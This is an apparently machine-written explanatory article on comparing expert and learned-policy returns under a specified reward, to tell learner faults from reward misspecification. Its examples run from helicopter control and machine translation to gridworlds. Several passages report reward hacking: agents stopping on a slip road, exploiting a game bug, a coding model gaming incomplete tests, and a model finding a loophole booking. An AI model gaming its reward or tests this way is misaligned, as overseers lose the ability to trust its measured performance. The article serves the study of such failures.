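# Scoring expert demonstrations under the specified reward to find misspecification

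## What the check compares and where it comes from

Scoring expert demonstrations under the specified reward is a diagnostic for trained agents that behave badly. The designers take a run in which a human expert, a planning program or a script did the task better than the agent. They score this run under the reward used to train the agent and compare the result with the agent's score. If the expert's score is higher, the agent has missed behaviour that would have earned more, and the designers need to improve the learning. If the expert's score is the same or lower, the reward scores the worse behaviour at least as high as the better behaviour, and further training on that reward is unlikely to help.

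The check is used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most of a numerical reward. Researchers at IBM described the same comparison for machine translation in 1990, before it was used in reinforcement learning. A version developed on a model helicopter at Stanford University shows the parts of the comparison most clearly.

### A helicopter that lands badly

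A skilled pilot can land a helicopter safely after its engine fails by using autorotation, which means turning height into rotor speed during the descent and keeping enough of that speed to control the landing. *Autonomous Autorotation of an RC Helicopter* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2008) presented the first controller to do this without a pilot, on a remote-controlled helicopter. Andrew Ng, who worked on that project, uses the manoeuvre as a teaching example in his draft book *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018). In his example, a team trains a controller to land with the engine off, but its landings are bumpier and less safe than a human pilot's.

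The controller is a *policy*, a rule that picks the next control input from the helicopter's current state (its position, orientation and speed). One flight under that policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and inputs. The *specified reward* is the scoring rule the team actually gave the learner. In Ng's example, a crash might score −1,000 and a safe landing a positive number that depends on its smoothness. Often the rule scores each moment separately, and the *return* is then the total over the trajectory. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) write the learner's target as the expected value of R(s₀, u₀) + R(s₁, u₁) + … + R(s_H, u_H), where s is the state, u the control input and H the last time step. This sum weights every time step equally, though some specifications discount later rewards so that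 they count for less.

The team wants a safe, gentle landing on the right spot. This is the *intended behaviour*, and the reward is an attempt to express it in numbers. A hand-written reward has to weigh the bump at touchdown against the distance from the landing spot and the roughness of the ride, and the designer can get any of those weights wrong. *Misspecification* means that a high return does not correspond to the intended behaviour. A recording of the pilot's landing is an *expert demonstration*.

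Ng taught the diagnostic at Stanford using a simpler task, holding the helicopter near a chosen position. In his lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, the team builds a simulator, sets the cost J to the squared distance between the helicopter and the desired position, and runs a learning algorithm in the simulator to find the controller with the lowest cost. If the simulator is accurate, the algorithm minimises J, and minimising J produces good flight, the controller should fly well on the real helicopter. In the example it flies badly, so at least one of the three assumptions is false.

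The simulator comes first. If the controller flies well in simulation and badly in the air, the problem is in the simulator. Skipping this step can spoil the rest, because a learner that did its job perfectly in a faulty simulator may still lose to the pilot outdoors, and the scores alone would then point to the learning algorithm. If the controller flies badly in simulation too, the team compares costs:

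- If J(human) < J(learned), the learning algorithm is at fault. It was supposed to minimise J, and a human reached a lower value.
- If J(human) ≥ J(learned), the cost function is at fault. The controller did at least as well on J and still flew worse.

The lecture uses costs, where lower is better, so both inequalities reverse for rewards. Later in the same course, Ng uses rewards in *MachineLearning-Lecture19*, the transcript of a class from late 2007, and compares the pilot's average sum of rewards with the learned policy's. The *expert gap* is the expert's average minus the policy's. A positive gap shows a *learner fault*, which is a failure to find or keep behaviour that would earn more of the specified reward. If the expert really did fly better, a gap of zero or less shows a *misordering*, which means the reward scores worse behaviour at least as high as better behaviour.

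A sensible-looking cost can fail. Suppose the pilot lets the helicopter drift half a metre from the mark but holds it steady, while the controller stays within ten centimetres by jerking the controls back and forth. The squared-distance cost is 0.25 per time step for the pilot and at most 0.01 for the controller, yet anyone watching would prefer the pilot's flight. The cost has no term for jerkiness, so a better optimiser would not fix the problem.

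Something similar happened on the real machine. Abbeel and colleagues found in 2006 that their controllers switched rapidly between low and high inputs and flew poorly, so they added a penalty for changing the inputs from one time step to the next. The penalty worked for a steeply pitched circle, but flips and rolls need fast changes. For those, the team planned a sequence of inputs and penalised only departures from the plan. The final reward had 24 terms. To set their weights, the team recorded a pilot's flight and raised or lowered the weights of the terms on which the controller differed most from the pilot. They compared the flights term by term instead of by total score, but they also used the recorded flight to find where the reward needed changing.

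Ng argues for running the check before repairing anything mostly because it can prevent wasted time. In Stanford University's *MachineLearning Lecture11*, the transcript of the class in which he introduced the diagnostic, he warned that someone could spend six years and write a doctoral thesis on a better helicopter simulator and gain nothing if the fault lay elsewhere. When a student asked what had been wrong with the helicopter, Ng answered that it changed all the time but was quite often the simulator. The three-way split does not cover every possible fault. Another student suggested that the hardware might be distorting the control signals, and Ng said he had seen this on other robots and could not think of a good diagnostic for it.

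### The Optimization Verification test

*Machine Learning Yearning* calls the comparison the Optimization Verification test and extends it to any system that scores possible outputs and searches for the one with the highest score. Ng's main example is a speech recognition system that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". The system scores each candidate sentence by estimating the probability that it is the right transcription of the audio. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000ᴺ sentences of length N, far too many to score, so the system uses beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only a few top candidates at each step.

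The wrong transcription has two possible causes. Beam search may have missed the correct sentence although it scores higher, or the correct sentence may not score higher at all. To find out which, the team scores both sentences:

- Score(correct) > Score(output): the search is at fault. Ng suggests, for example, widening the beam.
- Score(correct) ≤ Score(output): the scoring function is at fault, and the team should improve how it estimates the scores.

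A tie counts against the scoring function, since it should have given the correct sentence a higher score. Ng applies the test to each error in a development set and tallies the results, so that a single odd example does not determine what to work on.

In the speech example the team has the right answer, a *reference solution*, while in the helicopter example it has only a pilot who is good but probably not optimal. Ng points out that this is enough, because the comparison output has to be better than the system's output but need not be the best possible. If any output scores higher than the system's own, the system has not found the maximum. If a better output fails to score higher than a worse one, the scoring function has ranked that pair wrongly. Neither conclusion requires knowing the optimum. This matters in practice because nobody knows the optimal behaviour for most tasks worth automating,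 while a competent human is often available.

The "expert" can even be another algorithm. In Ng's lecture example, a spam filter based on logistic regression misclassifies 2% of spam and 2% of genuine mail, which is too much genuine mail to lose. A support vector machine, another kind of classifier, misclassifies 10% of spam but only 0.01% of genuine mail, which is acceptable. The team would prefer to deploy logistic regression because it takes less computation to run, so it scores the support vector machine's parameters under the objective that logistic regression was maximising. If they score higher than the logistic regression's own parameters, the optimiser has not converged. If they don't, the objective does not track the weighted accuracy that the team cares about. Ng told the class that people very often keep working on the optimiser when the problem is the objective. That is a practitioner's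 impression rather than a measured frequency, but the translation literature does have counts.

### Search errors and model errors in translation

In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) translated French into English by scoring candidate English sentences. They multiplied the probability of the English sentence by the probability that a translator would turn it into the given French. Their search could not try every sentence. When it returned a bad translation, they proposed comparing its score with that of the English sentence a human translator had been working from. The models were at fault if the bad translation scored higher. If it scored lower, the search had failed to find the most likely sentence, which they called a *search error*. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, uses the matching term *model error* for a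 misordering, in which the model gives a higher probability to a worse translation.

Brown and colleagues warned that although a search error proves that the search failed, correcting the search might only find an even more probable sentence that is also wrong. So a positive expert gap does not show that the reward is correctly specified.

Germann, Jahr and colleagues (2004) could measure how often the warning applies because they had built a slow program that always found the top-scoring translation within a fixed search space. In *Fast and optimal decoding for machine translation*, they compared it with a fast, greedy program. On 101 sentences of eight words, the greedy program missed the top-scoring translation 43 times, and in 37 of those cases its output was wrong. Perfect search would have corrected only 4 of those 37, and it would have replaced a correct translation with a wrong one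 in 5 other cases. The sample is small and one person judged the translations, but most of the errors clearly came from the models.

Neural networks later replaced these hand-assembled models, and the imbalance became more extreme. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to search a neural translation model exactly. Each added word lowers a translation's log-probability, so their search can drop any partial translation whose log-probability is already below that of the best complete one. When they ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, the highest-scoring translation was empty for 51.8% of them.

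Ordinary beam search, keeping ten candidates, never returned an empty translation, but it missed the top-scoring output for 57.7% of the sentences. Those misses kept the system usable. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations (higher is better), while exact search scored 2.1. Widening the beam to 100 reduced the search errors only to 53.6%, and BLEU falls as beams grow because the translations become too short. Ng suggests fixing a search fault with a wider beam, which can therefore make the output worse even when the diagnosis of a search fault is correct. Stahlberg and Byrne also traced much of the problem to length. On the part of the test set where they could force exact search to produce translations as long as the human ones, it scored 37.9 and beam search scored 37.0.

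*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that the empty translations need not come from poor training, because a perfectly trained model can have the same defect. Suppose a sentence has 20 good translations, all equally likely, and a fraction ε of the training examples contains one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad one ε/10, so the good ones are more probable as long as ε is below 1/3. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable abstracts, each one has so little probability that a bad output is the most probable unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. When ε is tiny but above that threshold, sampling from the model would almost never produce a bad output, but searching for the most probable output would find one every time. On this argument, the probabilities can be exactly right and still be the wrong thing to maximise.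 The paper also reports an exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model, in which the top-scoring response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts.

Changing the score while keeping the search the same gives the most direct evidence of where such a fault lies. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) reports beam search on three language models, first scored by perplexity, a measure of how probable the text is under the model that generated it. Going from one candidate to four lowered Llama's performance by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, and left Qwen's roughly unchanged. When the scores came from a separately trained reward model instead, the wider beam improved performance by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen.

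### What the check needs

To run the comparison, a team must be able to compute the reward on runs the learner did not produce. This was simple for the helicopter. Ng describes flying it and adding up the rewards over the states it passed through, whoever was at the controls.

The check also needs expert runs that are better than the policy's. Ng told his students that the diagnostic applied only because the project had an exceptionally good pilot. But Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) report later controllers that flew as well as their expert pilot, and often better, on maneuvers that included autorotation landings, so the same pilot's flights would no longer work for checking them.

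The last requirement is a way to judge which behaviour is better without using the specified reward. For the spam filter this was weighted accuracy, and for the helicopter it was the observation that the human flew better. If the team had judged the flights by the cost function, the flight with the lower cost would have been better by definition, and no comparison could have exposed a fault in the cost function.

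## What each result proves and what it does not

To make the comparison, someone judges which behaviour is better without using the specified reward, and someone adds up the specified reward for each. The judgement and the totals can each favour the expert or the policy, so there are four possible results. Ng needs only two of them, because he assumes that the human's run is better. The other two occur when a run that the team recorded as "expert" is worse than the policy's.

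### The expert gap and its four readings

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews rewards that researchers have used to train self-driving cars. It distinguishes G(τ), the return of a single trajectory τ, from J(π), the expected return of a policy π. J(π) is the average of G(τ) over all the trajectories the policy can produce, weighted by their probability. Nobody can observe J(π) directly, but the mean return over a sample of trajectories from the policy is an unbiased estimate of it.

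Let π_E stand for the expert's way of acting and π_L for the trained policy. The expert gap is then

Δ = J(π_E) − J(π_L),

where both terms use the specified reward and the specified discount.

| | Expert scores higher (Δ > 0) | Policy scores higher (Δ < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert behaves better** | Learner fault | Misordering against the expert |
| **Policy behaves better** | Misordering against the policy | No fault shown |

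As in Ng's test, a tie counts against the reward, whichever row it falls in.

A misordering against the policy is easy to mistake for a learner fault, because the gap is positive in both. Anthropic mentions a case where its model Opus 4.5 found a better flight booking for the user through a loophole and failed the test as written. In a case like this, the policy could earn more reward, but only by behaving worse. A team that looked only at the scores and tried to improve the learning would train out the good behaviour.

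"No fault shown" is a weak result because the test compared only one pair of behaviours, which the reward ranked correctly.

### What a positive gap proves

Let Π be the set of policies the learner could have produced, given its observations, available actions and network size. Let J* be the highest expected return of any policy in Π.

1. By definition, J* ≥ J(π) for every policy π in Π.
2. If the expert's behaviour is available to the learner, meaning that π_E is in Π, then J* ≥ J(π_E).
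3. Subtracting J(π_L) from both sides gives J* − J(π_L) ≥ J(π_E) − J(π_L) = Δ.

If the expert averages 50 under the specified reward and the policy averages 30, the policy earns at least 20 less than it could have. The true shortfall may be much larger, since the expert may be far from the best. The comparison does not show why the policy fell short. It also does not depend on which behaviour is judged better, so it holds even when the policy's behaviour is judged better but the reward scores the expert higher.

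The condition in step 2 can fail. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a row of cells numbered from −N to N, with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end. The learner starts in the middle and sees only nearby cells, so it has to walk towards one end to find out. Suppose N is 10, the learner sees one cell in each direction and each step gives a reward of −0.1, with no discount. The expert always needs 10 steps. The learner's best plan is to walk 9 cells towards either end. Half the time the goal is there and the trip takes 10 steps; otherwise the learner turns round and the trip takes 28. The average is 19 steps, so the expert gap is 0.9 even though no learner with the same view could do better. Imitating the expert would make the learner slower, because from the learner's position the expert seems to go left half the time and right half the time.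 A learner that copies this takes 81 steps on average just to get within sight of an end.

*RAIL* (2026), which deals with training a student policy from a better-informed teacher, gives a condition that rules this out: given what the student observes, the teacher's action must not depend on anything else the teacher observes. The row of cells violates this condition because the middle looks the same to the learner wherever the goal is, but the expert's move depends on the goal's location. The condition is stricter than the proof needs, since J* ≥ J(π_E) also holds if a learner that cannot copy the expert can earn as much in some other way.

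The proof is also about average scores, which a single demonstration may not reflect. Suppose a bet pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the team records the expert making the bet once and winning, the expert scores 10. A policy that always makes the same bet averages 5, so the apparent gap of 5 is due to luck.

### A misordering does not depend on the learner

The team can compute a return from a trajectory, a reward function and a discount factor without knowing who produced the trajectory or how. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) states that a reward function and a discount factor together rank all trajectories with the same starting point. They also rank probability distributions over trajectories, including some that no policy could produce by looking only at the current state. A human expert who acts on memory therefore still has a return to compare. This comparison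 doesn't depend on whether the learner could have imitated the expert, although the learner branch does.

Knox and colleagues used this method to examine driving rewards without training anything. They compared two hypothetical trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine published reward functions, and the trip that ends in a crash scored higher under seven of them.

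A designer can easily write a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre of progress and loses 100 for a collision. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400, while a parked car scores 0. A better learning algorithm, a larger network or a longer training run would not change either score.

The diagnosis depends on the judgement that staying parked is better. Knox and colleagues also point out that one misordered pair shows that the reward is flawed but not how serious the flaw is, although a strong preference between the two trajectories is a hint. The parked car is a useful reference because it is roughly what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the value of that outcome as the line between helpful and harmful performance.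 A reward that scores a crash above a parked car therefore ranks a harmful outcome above not deploying the agent. But they note that a robot that knocks over a vase also does worse than no robot, and nobody would call that a catastrophe, so falling below this line does not show how bad the result is.

### One gridworld, two faults

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a browser tool for teaching reinforcement learning on a grid small enough to work through by hand. The grid has five rows and five columns, numbered from 0. The agent starts in the top-left cell, (0, 0), and should reach the goal in the bottom-right, (4, 4). There are pits at (1, 3) and (3, 1) and walls at (1, 1) and (2, 3). The run ends when the agent enters the goal or a pit. That final step earns the reward for the goal or the pit, and every other step earns a reward of −0.1.

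The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each move in each cell and updates an estimate after every move. In the experiments on pit rewards, it trained for 600 runs, picking a random move 30% of the time and otherwise the move with the highest estimate. The goal is normally worth 10 and a pit −10, but students can change both numbers. They raise the pit reward to 5 in one exercise and to 20 in another.

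With a discount of 0.95, a reward that arrives one step later counts for 5% less. The shortest path to the goal takes eight steps, so it has seven step costs followed by the goal reward:

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 10 × 0.95⁷ = −0.603 + 6.983 = 6.38.

The shortest path to a pit takes four steps. With a pit reward of R, it returns

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + R × 0.95³ = −0.2853 + 0.8574R.

This is about 4.00 when R is 5 and 16.86 when R is 20. In both experiments the agent learned to walk into a pit in 10 out of 10 training runs with different random seeds. If a walk to the goal serves as the expert demonstration, the comparison comes out as follows:

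| Pit reward | Expert, to the goal | Policy, to the pit | Expert gap | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | 2.38 | Learner fault |
| 20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | −10.48 | Misordering against the expert |

The grid is small enough that Jueng could also run value iteration, which calculates the best achievable return from every cell. With a pit reward of 5, the best return from the start is 6.38, so the gap between the expert and the policy happens to equal the policy's full shortfall. The check would also have worked with a less skilled expert who took ten steps to reach the goal and scored 5.56, still 1.56 above the policy. That gap would understate the shortfall but give the same diagnosis. For a helicopter, nobody can calculate the best return, so a lower bound like this is all a team can expect.

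The diagnosis changes at the pit reward for which the two paths tie. Setting −0.2853 + 0.8574R equal to 6.38 gives R = 7.774, the figure that Jueng found by numerical search. The geometry of the grid gives it more directly. One of the shortest paths to the goal runs along the top row through (0, 3), the cell just above a pit. Up to that cell the two paths are identical. From there the agent can step down and collect R at once, or walk five more steps to the goal, which is worth

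10 × 0.95⁴ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) = 8.145 − 0.371 = 7.774.

Without the discount, those five steps would be worth 10 − 0.4 = 9.6. A pit reward of 9 ranks the two paths in the wrong order with a discount of 0.95, but in the right order with a plain sum. The team therefore has to keep the discount fixed, among other things, when it compares scores.

Jueng admits to having first misread the experiment with a pit reward of 5 as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. The mistake is understandable, because the pit carried a positive reward and the agent went to it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any environment and any policy, there is a reward function that makes the policy optimal. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a bad policy is optimal under the reward actually in use. That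 requires comparing scores, and with a pit reward of 5 the scores show that the agent could have earned more under the reward it was given.

The agent missed out on reward because the pit is closer to the start than the goal and ends the run. Once the agent had found the pit, it rarely got far enough to learn the goal's value, and all its training runs ended in a pit. With the normal penalty of −10, the same algorithm found the best path, so changing the pit reward contributed to the failure. The diagnosis of "learner fault" rules out only the explanation that the agent was already getting as much reward as it could. It does not mean that the learning algorithm is the only thing worth changing. More exploration might help the agent find the goal, and restoring the penalty would also work.

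### How a weak learner hides a bad reward

It is tempting to read a positive gap as a clean bill of health for the reward. The gridworld with a pit reward of 20 shows why this is wrong. Suppose the team stops training so early that the agent wanders for 100 steps without reaching the goal or a pit. Its return is

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁹⁹) = −1.99.

The expert still scores 6.38, so the gap (expert minus agent) is 8.37 and the test indicates a fault in the learner. This is correct, since the agent scores 18.85 below the best achievable return. But that best return comes from walking into a pit. If the team responds by improving the training, the agent will learn to walk into the pit, and the gap will drop to −10.48.

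A competent policy can also hide the problem. Suppose the agent reaches the goal in eight steps and the demonstrator took ten. The policy is better and scores higher, 6.38 against 5.56, so the check shows no fault. The reward is still misspecified, but the agent has not yet discovered the pit.

In the translation model that Stahlberg and Byrne studied, greedy search, which picks the most probable next word at every step, missed the top-scoring output for 73.6% of the sentences. It also never returned an empty translation, even though for many sentences an empty translation scored higher than both the greedy and human ones. A team that saw a human translation outscore the greedy one could rightly conclude that the search had failed, but it would not discover the high-scoring empty translations.

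Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how faults in a reward emerge as learners get stronger. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained networks of different sizes on them and measured the results with a separate "true" reward. In one task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The aim was to keep the average journey time short, but the specified reward was the average speed of the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the traffic behind them. Larger networks learned to stop on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway did not have to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car made no progress.

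The true reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine flawed rewards, and in four of those the drop was sudden. A team that had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. Longer training had a similar effect in Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river. The specified reward penalised jerky movement too lightly. It and the true reward both rose at first, but further training lowered the true reward.

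The same thing happens with language models. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model on an incomplete set of tests and evaluated it separately on a complete set. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near training step 100 and later fell to 0.12. Sustained gaming of the incomplete tests began only around step 164, so an evaluation at step 100 would have measured the model at its best.

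A positive gap applies only to the policy the team tested. After the learner improves, the team has to run the comparison again, even though neither the reward nor the expert has changed.

### When the best policy is still the right one

A misordering invites the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a learner that maximised the specified reward would behave badly. Consider three policies, where the true value measures how well each one does the intended task:

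| | Specified return | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy under the specified reward | 10 | 10 |
| Trained policy | 7 | 3 |
| Expert | 6 | 8 |

The expert does the task much better than the trained policy (8 against 3) but earns a lower return under the specified reward (6 against 7). The gap of −1 shows that the reward ranks these two in the wrong order. Yet the policy with the highest specified return is also the best at the task. If the learner improved its return from 7 to 10, the bad behaviour would disappear without any change to the reward.

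This example also has a learner fault, since the trained policy's return is 3 below the best return. The check cannot detect this because it compares the trained policy only with the expert, which earned less. The advice to repair the reward after a misordering is therefore a sensible guess about where the main problem lies, but the scores alone cannot prove that more training would fail. With a pit reward of 20, value iteration proved that the agent had nothing left to learn.

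*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls a specified reward hackable with respect to the true reward if some change of policy would raise the specified reward and lower the true one. One such change is enough, so we can't tell from hackability alone whether training will produce a good or bad policy.

Some of the rewards Pan and colleagues tested were flawed in this less harmful way. In another Riverraid experiment, the specified reward favoured staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score, which normally rises when the player shoots enemies. Larger networks shot less but flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. Under the same reward, though, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, which let them collect the survival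 reward without playing.

A slow expert can produce a harmless misordering in the gridworld. With a pit reward of 5, the best policy still goes to the goal, as the designers want. Suppose the person recording the demonstration keeps doubling back and reaches the goal in sixteen steps. The discount shrinks the goal reward and the step costs add up, so the demonstration returns 3.56, while the agent that falls into the pit gets 4.00. Reaching the goal late is still better than falling into a pit, so this is a true misordering, and the check points to the reward. A fourteen-step demonstration would return 4.16, and the check would point to the learner instead.

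## Recording expert runs and scoring them on equal terms

In the gridworld with a pit reward of 5, a fourteen-step demonstration suggested that the learner was at fault, while a sixteen-step one suggested that the reward was, although the agent and the reward were the same. The diagnosis therefore depends on whose runs the team uses, how good those runs are, and whether the team scores them under the same conditions as the policy's runs.

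### Choosing an expert

The expert has to attempt the intended task rather than try to earn a high score. If the pit gives 20 points and the team asks a person to collect as many points as possible, they will walk into the pit, just as the agent does, and the team will learn nothing from comparing two identical runs. Asking the person to reach the goal instead will expose the fault. It is safest not to show demonstrators the score.

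This also limits the use of other trained agents as experts. ManiSkill's *Setup*, a documentation page for a robotics simulator, distinguishes demonstrations by human operators, motion planners and policies trained with reinforcement learning. If a policy trained on the reward under test outscores the agent, the agent has missed a higher-scoring behaviour. But such a policy may have learned the same bad behaviour as the agent, so it is a poor choice for finding a misordering.

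Humans are usually the most expensive experts, and their skill varies a great deal. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often report scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that the median world record on that scale is about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, had a median of about 200% on the same scale, but only 4.2% when the world records were set as 100%. On a typical game, the expert gap would therefore be negative if the expert were the tester and positive if it were the record holder. Record holders also play for points, so their runs can reveal a learner fault but can't show whether the game score rewards the kind of play the designers want.

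A human may also misunderstand the task, and recording more runs won't correct this. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with the related problem of working out a reward from demonstrations, finds that when the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, the resulting bias remains however many demonstrations the learner receives. If a pilot thinks a quick landing matters more than a soft one, a hundred flights will give the team a precise average for the wrong task. The team can reduce this risk by writing down the task beforehand and having someone other than the demonstrator judge the runs. It should also record who the experts were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of human participants, how the testers recruited them, and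 any differences between the humans' test and the model's.

Planning programs can produce far more runs than people can, but they often do well because they read the simulator's internal state. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) studied PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver for the CARLA driving simulator. PDM-Lite reads the exact position and speed of every road user, so it can brake for a pedestrian the car's cameras cannot see, or pull out with almost no safety margin. They modified it to ignore road users outside the cameras' view and to slow down at night and in heavy rain. The original and modified drivers both scored 73 on a set of long routes. A network trained to imitate the original scored about 23 on those routes, and about 34 when trained on the modified driver's runs instead.

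Two experts can therefore have equal scores even though the learner could reproduce much more of one expert's behaviour than the other's. As in the row of cells with a hidden goal, a positive gap may partly measure the value of information only the expert can see, so the team should restrict the planner's inputs where it can before attributing the gap to the learner.

Human drivers create a similar mismatch. *IGDrivSim* (2024) points out that people don't perceive the same things a car's sensors detect, and that the sensors may cover a driver's blind spots.

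A hand-written script takes little effort to write and gives the same run every time. In the gridworld, "right four times, then down four times" is a complete expert. But a fixed list of moves works only if the environment is predictable. To stop agents from memorising sequences, Toromanoff and colleagues make the Atari environment repeat the previous action with a probability of 25%. If the gridworld did this, one time in four the script's first move down would become another move right, into the edge of the grid, and the script would run out of moves before reaching the goal. A script that checks the agent's position before each move would recover. The person writing a script may also know the reward code well, and could easily write the script to score well rather than to do the intended task, without meaning to.

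For a small version of the task, a program can calculate the best behaviour exactly. Jueng's grid has 25 cells with four moves each, so value iteration takes almost no computing time. But the best run under the specified reward may be the behaviour the team is worried about, as it is with a pit reward of 20. The team therefore has to solve the intended task, which here means finding the shortest safe path to the goal, and then score that path under the specified reward. A small version can also leave out whatever the full-size agent exploits; for example, a grid without pits would reveal no problem at any pit reward.

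### How GroundAct checked its expert runs

In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested program-generated expert runs against people. GroundAct is a benchmark in which language-model agents act in rooms described in text, where they might have to find a cloth before they can clean a stain, or get a partner to help with a cabinet too heavy for one agent. An "oracle" program with complete knowledge of the environment generated the expert runs.

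The team first replayed each run in the simulator to check that every action was possible at the time, that the run ended in the goal state, and that no step broke a physical limit. The program had up to three attempts at each of 1,518 scenarios. It failed on 18, which the team removed, leaving 1,500.

A run can pass those checks and still be inefficient. The team therefore drew 100 scenarios from across the task types and had two human experts solve them independently, without seeing the oracle's runs. The oracle needed no more steps than the humans in 94% of cases. Wang and colleagues describe the other 6% as different but equally valid solutions, such as using another tool or route.

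This is good evidence that the oracle's runs are efficient. Step count would not reveal that a fast run did something undesirable that the goal condition doesn't cover, so a team looking for a flawed reward would also want the humans to judge the behavior in the runs. The comparison also doesn't show whether the language models could have matched the oracle, because they had to explore rooms that the oracle already knew.

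Five reviewers also checked the tasks, each assessing about 720 scenarios at three to four minutes per scenario and $20 an hour. In total, this took roughly 180 to 240 hours and cost roughly $3,600 to $4,800, not counting training. The reviewers rejected 286 of 1,804 scenarios that had passed the automatic checks, most often because the instructions were ambiguous or the task was impossible.

### What has to match

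The expert and the policy need the same start states, observations, actions, time limit, termination rule, reward code and discount. These should also match those used in training, because the check measures how well the learner did on the problem it was given.

An expert's score can depend more on the start state than on skill. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) reports that an expert policy's returns varied widely with the starting point, since from a bad start even an expert may only be able to recover. If the expert gets the easy starts, the gap in scores will be too large. Reusing a random seed doesn't always produce matching starts. In ManiSkill, the same seed gives different starts on a CPU and a GPU. Restoring a saved state helps, but ManiSkill's *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation* notes that a saved state omits some details, including surface textures,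 the positions of fixed cameras and the stiffness of the robot's controller. Two runs from the same saved state can still look different to a policy that works from images.

The team can measure how much unequal observations matter by giving the policy the expert's information and testing it again. Wang and colleagues did this by showing language models the complete map of each environment. On tasks that required finding a tool, Qwen2.5-72B's success rate rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, so not knowing where things were had caused much of its difficulty. On tasks where the agent had to realise that it needed a partner, the map lowered success from 65.4% to 42.5%, apparently because the extra detail obscured what mattered. Since extra information can help or hurt, the team has to measure its effect.

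The expert and the agent have to choose from the same actions, because removing useless ones makes a task easier. An Atari console has 18 possible actions, but many researchers gave their agents only those that had an effect in the game being played. Toromanoff and colleagues used all 18 in every game.

Time limits strongly affect scores in games where a good player never dies. In Atlantis and Enduro, the score grows roughly in proportion to playing time, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. World records took several hours, while agents were usually limited to 30 minutes. Across all the games, though, removing the 30-minute limit raised Rainbow's median score only slightly, from 2.61% to 2.83% of the world record.

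The termination rule decides when a run stops earning reward. Suppose a robot earns up to 10 points per step, depending on how close it is to finishing, and a run lasts at most 200 steps. The expert finishes at step 50, having averaged 4 points per step. The policy stays just short of the goal for all 200 steps, earning 6 points per step, and scores 1,200. If a run ends on success, the expert scores only 200. If the run continues after success and the finished task keeps earning 10 points per step, the expert scores 200 + 1,500 = 1,700.

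ManiSkill recommends letting all runs continue after success when evaluating policies that learned from demonstrations. This treats the expert and the learner equally, but it can hide a fault in the reward. If the learner's training runs ended on success, hovering did earn more than finishing, and the expert's low score reflects a real error in how the reward ranks the two behaviors. The diagnosis should therefore use the same rule for ending runs as training did.

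Reward code can change without anyone noticing. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original reward functions in Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 robot-arm tasks, had been replaced without documentation. In the pick-and-place task, the old code gave up to about 1,200 points per step, and the new code gives up to 10. Researchers then compared methods trained on different versions. One publication reported success rates on ten tasks of 88.7% for a method called MOORE and 71.8% for an older method, Soft Modularization. McLean and colleagues got 71.4% for Soft Modularization with the old rewards. With the new rewards, Soft Modularization reached 84.9%, slightly above MOORE's 83.2%.

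Those success rates differed because the rewards changed what the agents learned. A change in reward code distorts a comparison of returns more directly. Demonstrations with rewards saved under the old code could show returns a hundred times higher than those of any policy scored under the new code. The team should ignore saved rewards and recompute them with the version used in training.

### A change of discount can reverse the verdict

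With a pit reward of 9, as already noted, the discount decides which of the gridworld's two paths scores higher. The full comparison shows how the diagnosis changes with it:

| Discount | Expert, to the goal | Policy, to the pit | Expert gap | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.38 | 7.43 | −1.05 | Misordering |
| None | 9.3 | 8.7 | 0.6 | Learner fault |

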